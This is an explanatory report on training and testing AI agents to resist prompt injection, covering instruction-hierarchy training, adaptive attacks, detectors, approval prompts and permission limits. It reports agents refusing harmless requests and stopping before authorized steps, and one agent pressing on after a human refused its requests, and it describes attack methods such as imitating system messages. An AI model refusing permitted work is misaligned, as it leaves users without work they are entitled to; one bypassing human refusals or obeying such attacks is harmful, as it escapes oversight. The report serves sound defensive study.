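Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer version of this training, which OpenAI tried on a small model, GPT-5-Mini. They define the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be all the responses the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the system. Then, for each role in turn,

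Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The agent should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. The planted line in the running club's build log is compatible with them, so the agent has to learn separately not to follow instructions that appear in a log.

The training works in four steps:

1. The researchers prepare a task with a high-ranking instruction, such as to leave out a certain word, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. They also write a short program that checks whether an answer obeys the high-ranking instruction.
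2. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, writes a message for the slot that is meant to make the first model break the instruction. It tests the message on the current version of the first model and revises it, up to a fixed number of tries.
3. The first model answers the finished prompt several times, and the program scores each answer.
4. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

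The attacks get harder as the model improves, because the attacker always works against the latest version. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means the model obeyed the wrong instruction, not that it lacked the skill. Guo and colleagues score the results with a program because a model in training can learn to fool a model acting as the judge.

A model could also do well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing such a request counts as a failure.

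OpenAI also trains agents on attacks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes an automated attacker that looks for planted instructions that work on the company's browser agent over long tasks. When it finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent to resist it. Developers could similarly train a coding agent on build logs, some with planted requests, and reward it for fixing the build without acting on those requests. If agents obey instructions in error messages because training rewarded them for applying suggested fixes, this training should weaken the habit.

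Other researchers have changed how the model receives text. A method called Instructional Segment Embeddings adds a signal to every token that marks its level in the hierarchy, instead of relying on the role label at the start of a message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines this with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and extends the hierarchy beyond the usual three or four levels. Marking every token should help most if role confusion is the main problem, but it would still give every line of a build log the same mark.

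The same paper cites two discouraging results from 2025. In one benchmark, open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. In another study, claims of expertise could override the hierarchy in deployed models, as the social-pressure view would predict.

### How far the training carries over

After training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The gains varied widely between tests:

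| Test | Resisted before training | Resisted after |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, OpenAI's internal benchmark | 44% | 100% |
| Planted instructions and role conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |

The internal benchmark is the most interesting of these because it differs so much from the training tasks. Those mostly set simple rules for an answer, while the benchmark's attacks are meant to make an agent do things like send malicious emails, so memorizing the training attacks would not have helped much.

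The model's answers depended on what the higher-ranking message permitted as well as on how the request looked. In a version of another benchmark, TensorTrust, where the higher-ranking instruction allowed what the lower-ranking message asked for, the model's score hardly changed (91% before training, 90% after). This counts against the possibility that training simply made the model more likely to reject any request that looks like an attempt to override its instructions.

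That still falls short of judging text by its source. A more direct test would put the same sentence in the user's message and then in a tool result, and check whether the trained model obeys it only when it comes from the user. Role probes could show whether the model's internal treatment of the sentence had changed too.

### Attackers who adapt

The internal benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, so a score of 100% shows only that the model resists those attacks. A real attacker can keep changing the text until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses against such attackers. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

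In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better ones. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

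| Defense against planted instructions | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% |
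| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, but 96% of the adaptive ones. A model that had learned to ignore commands in tool output, however they were worded, would not show such a gap.

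The attacks on models trained with examples mostly worked by imitating system messages. An attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task. Imitating a trusted role and fitting in with the task are also the two cues best supported by controlled experiments.

The conditions favored the attackers, who had practically unlimited computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores when attacking them. Someone who plants a line in a build log usually never learns what the agent did with it, but can buy the same coding agent and test attacks on it privately, so the lack of feedback protects less than it seems to.

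Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed quickly. Training helped only when it continually generated new attacks against the model, and then only against the kinds of attack it generated. IH-Challenge, which Nasr co-authored, also generates new attacks during training.

To test the result, Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and type of task.

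| Model | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini before training | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

Training cut the success rate by about two thirds, even though the workers made more attempts. The monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each answer against the hierarchy, reduced successes from about 31 to 19. Its benefit is less certain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

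This is a much better result than MetaSecAlign's, but the two are hard to compare. The workers attacked the same 19 types of task the model had trained on, and they could search for attacks far less extensively than an automated attacker can. None of those tasks involved a coding agent reading a log.

Guo and colleagues then froze the trained model and trained a second model to attack it, rewarding the attacker each time it caused a violation. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout its training, though more slowly when the monitor was on. The frozen model evidently still had weaknesses that a persistent search could find. In practice the company could keep training its model too, and Guo and colleagues suggest training the two models against each other.

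### Developers' figures for coding

Anthropic publishes attack success rates in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The rates for planted instructions in coding tasks are low. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reproduces them for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives them for two later models.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate in coding tasks |
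|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 or 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario, adaptive | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario, adaptive | 0.41% |

The Opus 4.5 and 4.6 figures are for the models without added safeguards. Opus 4.8 is not necessarily worse than Opus 4.6, because the later test may have been different and harder.

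If the 0.41% for Fable 5 is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to attack. If it is instead the share of individual attempts that worked, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed about 56% of the time (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰).

Attempts are not really independent, though. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.7% chance of success, 200 attempts would have succeeded in about three quarters of cases. They succeeded in only 17.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few situations where the model was weak, while in most others all 200 attempts failed. A developer therefore can't infer much about the risk in a particular project from an average rate.

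Results for coding also don't carry over to other work. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A coding agent that can also use a browser or a desktop may therefore be much easier to attack than you would expect from its coding score.

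The available comparison with other companies' models is older. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. Rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. All three companies have since released newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

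Progress continued with Claude Opus 5 in July. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called it the company's model least susceptible to prompt injection so far. He added that the attack success rate falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode.

Wunderwuzzi's attack in August still beat the same model in Auto Mode. But the attack contained no malicious instruction, so training a model to distrust instructions in tool output can't be expected to stop it.

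Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, without the extra safeguards used in production. In other agent tests, however, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated. Resisting planted instructions and refusing harmful requests from users therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

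### Warnings in the system prompt

The easiest defense is to write a warning into the system prompt, but it gives limited protection. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which both change the prompt, and measured success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. They noticed no difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defenses.

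Guo and colleagues tested several protections, including a statement of the instruction hierarchy in the system prompt. Most of them made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant. After the training, they added little resistance and reduced the model's general ability more, and some reduced both resistance and general ability. A warning seems to be partly a substitute for training, so it adds less when a model has already been trained to follow the rule.

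Warnings also did little against the disguised attacks in *The Framing Gap*, and they did not stop Tenet's fake bug reports. A general warning doesn't help an agent that fails to recognize that the warning applies to the text it is reading.

### What resistance costs

A model that refuses everything is perfectly resistant. Guo and colleagues measured how close their training came to that by leaving out the harmless requests that only look forbidden:

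| Training tasks | Resistance | Correct handling of harmless requests | Helpfulness in safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless requests | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

Leaving them out raised resistance by 1.6 points but lowered helpfulness by 16, so a company that looked only at attack success rates would have picked the worse model.

Even the full training made GPT-5-Mini somewhat worse in conversation. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, o1, its win rate fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well its style suited users fell from 46% to 40%. Its results on hard science and mathematics questions stayed about the same. Many developers would accept these modest losses for an agent that regularly reads untrusted text.

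For coding, the most important side effect to check is whether a trained agent still takes good advice from its tools. An agent that distrusts every suggestion in an error message might ignore the compiler's correct spelling of `formatTime`, or repeat a failed call instead of changing the date that caused the failure. Scores on chat and mathematics don't measure this. A suitable test would give the agent pairs of build logs, one with a real suggested fix and one with a planted imitation, and count both the attacks it obeys and the real fixes it rejects. The same pairs could serve as training tasks, as the password requests did for GPT-5-Mini.

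Filters have this problem too. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text.

### Prompt injection as social engineering

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks could simply give the agent an order, but models have become better at ignoring those. The most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access.

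OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025, which worked 50% of the time in testing. The email read like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring and claimed the assistant was fully authorized to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside system. OpenAI reports that filters usually miss attacks as developed as this one because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

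The email's resemblance to a scam doesn't show that it worked on the model the way a scam works on a person. The user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a new employee process, so the planted steps also looked like part of the job. The claim of authorization could have worked because the model deferred to authority, or because the claim sounded like something only the user or the developer would say. Attackers may have moved to this style only because training had made cruder ones fail, as one would expect if models learn to recognize known attacks.

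The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. The cases differ in at least two important ways. A model receives its instructions and a stranger's text in a single sequence of tokens, whereas an employee can usually tell a manager's instructions from a stranger's letter. An attacker can also test an attack thousands of times on the same model that a company uses, which nobody can do with a particular employee.

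OpenAI's practical conclusion holds even if the comparison is inexact. A company that lets customer service staff give refunds assumes that some customers will fool them, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. Most attempts to extract private information fail because the model refuses, but if it is about to send something it learned in the conversation to a third party, a separate check either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The check depends on where the information is going, so it can work even when the attack has completely fooled the model.

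## What the human results say about calibrating agents

Training people works less well than hoped for several reasons, only some of which apply to agents. A finding about employees is useful for agents only if its cause also exists in a trained model.

### Failures that belong to people

Workplace training had weak results in large part because many people closed the training page within seconds or forgot the course within months. A model can't skip its training, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, which stay the same from one job to the next. The poor record of annual courses is therefore no reason to expect that training will fail for agents.

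A model can still lose what it learned if the company later trains it on something else. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, compared the open-weight model Gemma before and after defensive training, using 500 ordinary questions without attacks. Two standard training methods measurably changed the model's predictions on those questions. If defensive training can change predictions on unrelated questions, later training on another subject could weaken the defense. Unlike an employer, the company can catch the loss by repeating its old tests before each release.

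Some people are consistently more alert to phishing than others. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 43% of people who reported one simulated phishing email also reported the next, compared with 4% of those who hadn't reported the first. A small group of watchful people can warn everyone else. Copies of one model, however, all have the same weaknesses, so an attack that works reliably on one will probably work on the rest. A company can add some variety by having a different model check the agent's actions.

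### Findings that may carry over

Employees' click rates depended heavily on the lure, and results for agents depend just as much on the choice of attacks. Dhouib and colleagues measured attack success rates for two undefended models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gemma | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent (basic version) | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| AgentDojo | 39.5% | 11.7% |
| AgentDyn | 53.4% | 17.6% |

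These results are a reason not to borrow a difficulty scale made for people, or even for another model. InjecAgent's attacks were the most successful of the three sets against Nemotron but the least successful against Gemma, so a tester who used only InjecAgent would conclude that Gemma hardly needs a defense. Testers have to measure difficulty on several models instead of counting warning signs in the text.

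An employer needs an untrained control group partly because people who judge the same email twice may remember it the second time. A model normally starts each test with no memory of earlier ones, so a developer can run identical attacks before and after training, using the earlier model as the untrained control. Outsiders rarely have access to that earlier model. They usually compare successive releases, which differ in much more than their defensive training.

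Training a third copy for the same amount of time, but without any attacks, would also help a developer separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of practice on the tasks. After one kind of defensive training, Gemma's score on a test of office work rose from 55.9% to 61.5%. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the training tasks gave it useful practice in finishing long jobs.

People and agents also sometimes fail to act on what they know. Some Swiss employees who said they knew the warning signs still fell for every test email, and GPT-5.5 followed some planted instructions that it had flagged as suspicious. Tests of knowledge can mislead even when they closely resemble the real task. *Replication* (Canfield, 2017) found that people's scores on a phishing detection task were unrelated to whether their own computers contained malicious software or files.

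The similarity may be superficial, though. Employees often blamed a lack of time, which can't explain the model's behavior. The remedy also differs, because the software around an agent can detect a warning the agent writes and block its next action, while an employer can't see an employee's private doubts. The human results still suggest that tests should score what the agent does, because its comments on a suspicious instruction may not predict its actions.

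### Suspicion and the ability to discriminate

A company that wants its agent to refuse more planted instructions can make it more likely to refuse any instruction, or better at telling planted instructions from legitimate ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, measures these two changes separately.

The theory treats the agent as giving each instruction a suspicion score. Planted instructions score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The agent refuses every instruction that scores above a cutoff, called the criterion. Its hit rate is the share of planted instructions it refuses, and its false alarm rate is the share of legitimate ones it refuses. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

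d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The criterion is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A higher c means the agent needs more suspicion before it refuses. An agent that refuses at random has a d′ of zero, however many instructions it refuses. Both formulas assume the scores follow bell curves of equal width, which is an approximation.

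In these terms, an agent has calibrated trust if it discriminates as well as the available evidence allows and sets its criterion according to how harmful each kind of mistake is.

We can't calculate d′ from the workplace trials, because they counted clicks on phishing emails but not genuine emails that people wrongly rejected. Some laboratory studies count both kinds of error. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (Kleitman, Law and Kay, 2018), 150 students sorted 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails on behalf of a fictional PhD student. They rejected 66% of the phishing emails and 22% of the genuine ones, for a d′ of about 1.2. Students who did better on phishing emails tended to do worse on genuine ones (correlation −0.29), as we would expect if many of them differed more in suspicion than in skill.

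Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, gave 30 people a short training module, then asked them to judge pairs of emails on the same workplace topics. Participants caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and rejected 11.2% of the legitimate ones, for a d′ of about 1.9. The emails differed from those in the student study, so the higher figure is not evidence that the training worked.

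Winokur and colleagues also counted six warning signs in each email, such as urgent language or an outside sender. Each additional sign raised the odds of catching a phishing email by about 46%, but lowered the odds of accepting a legitimate one by about 32%. In an extreme case of the second effect, a participant trained by Sharevski and Jachim rejected a genuine email from a mayor's office because it used "authority". The lesson had taught the participant that phishers invoke authority without explaining that legitimate senders do too.

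In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024), 593 people practiced on 40 emails, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. People who practiced on more phishing became more willing to call an email phishing (their criterion, p < 0.001), but not significantly better at telling phishing from legitimate email (their sensitivity, p = 0.28). Deducting points for mistakes made no significant difference to either measure.

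Something similar may happen to models. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes defenses that reject most attacks but also refuse harmless inputs, because they rely on an instruction's position, certain trigger words or a sensitive topic. Separate filters trained mostly on attacks had the same problem.

### Ten thousand instructions

In an invented example, a coding agent encounters 10,000 instructions in tool output, of which 20 are planted. It refuses 14 of the 20 and 5% of the other 9,980, so its d′ is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17 before rounding. Its developer wants it to refuse 18 of the 20, and can get there in two ways:

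| Agent | Planted instructions refused | Legitimate instructions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 20 | About 499 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| More suspicious | 18 of 20 | About 1,870 | 2.17 | −0.20 |
| Better at discriminating | 18 of 20 | About 499 | 2.93 | 0.18 |

For the more suspicious agent, z(0.9) is 1.28, so z(false alarm rate) is 1.28 − 2.17, or −0.89, which gives a false alarm rate of 18.7%. The agent stops four more attacks but wrongly refuses about 1,370 more legitimate instructions, or roughly 340 for each additional attack stopped. Many of those instructions would be ordinary advice, such as the compiler's suggestion to use `formatTime`.

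Preventing an attack that would send the running club's membership list to a stranger may still justify 340 unnecessary refusals, but preventing an unwanted credit in a README would not. A calibrated agent therefore needs different criteria for different actions. It can achieve the results in the table's last row only with better evidence of where an instruction came from or whether it serves the task.

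Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, give a reason to start with suspicion anyway. They simulated the costs and benefits of anti-phishing programs and estimated that making people more cautious would have a greater net benefit than making them better at telling phishing from legitimate mail. The most vulnerable people in their model were both too trusting and poor at telling the two apart.

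The same can hold for an agent that is far too trusting. With a d′ of 2.17, an agent that refuses only 1% of legitimate instructions stops about 9 of the 20 attacks. Making it suspicious enough to stop 14 adds about 76 wrongful refusals for each additional attack stopped, compared with 340 for the next step. Because this ratio rises as the agent becomes more suspicious, a developer needs to know its current false alarm rate before deciding whether to make it more so.

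### What a test should report

Many published tests omit that number. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), most papers on protecting agents' memory build an attack, check whether the defense stops it, and report the attack success rate. A developer who reads only that rate can't tell the second agent in the table from the third.

Every test should therefore include many harmless instructions that resemble attacks. An agent that wrongly refuses none of 300 such instructions could still have a false alarm rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 wrongful refusals in the invented example.

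Evaluations should also report results by attack difficulty. An agent that refuses 14 of 20 attacks may have stopped all 14 crude ones and none of the 6 that looked like part of the job. An attacker who learned this would use only the second kind, and the agent's 70% hit rate would fall to zero. Running the untrained model on the same attacks and harmless instructions would show whether training changed the agent's sensitivity or only its criterion.

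The proportion of attacks matters less in a test of agents than in a test of people. In the laboratory studies, about half of the emails were phishing, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. A model that starts each run afresh can't learn from earlier runs that attacks are common, but it can learn this from its training data, so the proportion matters there.

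### Filters and labels

Employers supplement training by filtering email and changing how mail programs display it. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), people using an ordinary email display fell for 74% of phishing emails, and two existing aids reduced this to 57% and 61%. People using a new aid that made them inspect links were 5% to 7% worse at handling legitimate emails with links, although that difference could be due to chance.

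The closest equivalent for an agent is a detector, a small model that screens each tool output before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on harmless output from simulated tools. Their false alarm rates ranged from zero to more than 90%. PIGuard, a widely used detector, flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, including a plain confirmation that a password had changed. Blocking every flagged output would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, since one false alarm is enough to stop a task.

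To compare the detectors fairly, Liu then adjusted each one to a 1% false alarm rate. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, which correspond to d′ values of about 4.0 and 0.3. PIGuard's training data included examples from BIPIA, so its high score there is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks in other text.

The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 339 harmless outputs at its normal setting. It flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs from another benchmark. That rate would rarely interrupt a task with two or three tool results, but a coding agent may read a hundred. If the false alarms were independent, about half of runs of that length would contain at least one (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰).

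Dhouib and colleagues compared filtering tool output, and marking it as untrusted, with training on the same model, Gemma, in AgentDojo.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| Marking (Spotlighting) | 43.9% | 80.4% | 55.8% |
| Filtering (Prompt Guard 2) | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% |
| Training (SecAlign++) | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
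| Training (RAISED) | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

Marking didn't help here. The filter stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it didn't reduce the number of tasks the agent finished when there were no attacks. Under attack, though, the agent finished far fewer tasks, probably because the filter removed useful text along with the planted instruction. Both kinds of training did much better.

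Agents trained with SecAlign++ or another standard method sometimes stopped before a step the user had authorized, if the step depended on guidance from a tool. In one case, a user asked the agent to change a password and finish without help. The original model retrieved the verification code with its tools and completed the change, but a trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues attribute such failures to training that repeatedly discourages following tool output and seldom rewards it.

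RAISED was designed to avoid this. The original model invents and solves tasks that require it to act on legitimate guidance, such as a way to recover from a failed action. It also writes attacks to insert into the tool outputs. Training then teaches a copy of the model to respond to the attacked version of each task as the original responded to the clean one. The copy learns to disregard the planted text while still using the guidance around it, which should raise its sensitivity instead of just making it more suspicious.

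These results favor training over marking and simple filtering. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers have already broken all three kinds of defense.

Patel and Pai recommend that tools keep error codes separate from help text. An agent could then use the compiler's diagnosis even if it distrusted the advice beside it. They also suggest checking that an error message came from the system, and flagging action words such as "run" or "delete" inside it. Flagging those words would probably cause many false alarms, because Git and npm use them in genuine advice. Patel and Pai did not measure the benefits or drawbacks of these changes.

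### Asking the user

The agent could also ask the user before any step with serious consequences, but this brings back the human failures that a model lacks. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 people in a study read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed the actions without any prompts.

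Showing the user better evidence can help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers decided whether to approve an agent's actions, half of which broke a limit the user had set. For example, one agent was allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it was about to send contained the raw invoices. Four groups of 20 people each saw a different version of the approval screen. The last two columns below are calculated from the pooled decisions.

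| What the screen showed | Refused unsafe actions | Refused harmless actions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, linked to the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with more evidence became more suspicious and also better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones. If they had only become more suspicious, refusing 75.8% of unsafe actions would have meant refusing about 29% of harmless ones, twice the actual rate. They also took longer, with a median decision time of 33 seconds with the last screen and 16 with the first. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain, because the range for the difference in unsafe approvals includes zero.

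Most commercial agents provide much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that their approval prompts typically show a raw command on a single line. Users may be unable to judge even a short command from that line if it runs a script they haven't read.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

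The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The agent in this study overreached without a planted instruction, but a user who approves an unrequested payment would probably approve one that an attacker had suggested.

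### Limits outside the model

A permission limit can block an attack even if no one notices it. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a version of "Always Allow" that applies only within a stated boundary, such as sending email to addresses within the company. People granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as unlimited ones. Limited permissions let people avoid repeated prompts without giving the agent unlimited use of a tool.

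Hossain and colleagues also built an automatic check that can block an agent's actions. It records the sources of each file the agent creates, including the sources of any files used to make it. Before the agent sends anything, the check compares this record with the user's limits, and it blocks the action if the record is incomplete. The check doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work, so an agent that believes a planted instruction can't get around it by misreporting what it did. For one agent, the share of test cases with a completed unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks.

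*LivePI* (2026) reports that a two-layer defense added to the software around an agent disrupted ordinary tasks even less. No attack in a fixed set succeeded against the defense, and on a separate set of ordinary tasks it reviewed 8 of 899 tool calls and blocked one.

Recording sources in this way could help with the running club's build log, but only if the build tool noted which program printed each line. Wang and colleagues report that few systems protect such records from tampering, and that none of the benchmarks they cataloged tests the complete chain from source to action. Even a perfect record would show only who wrote a line, so the agent would still have to judge whether the advice in it was good.

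Limits also have to cover outcomes instead of particular commands. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. To protect its membership list, the running club has to block any transfer of the list outside the club, because an agent that is blocked from using one upload command may find another way to send the file.
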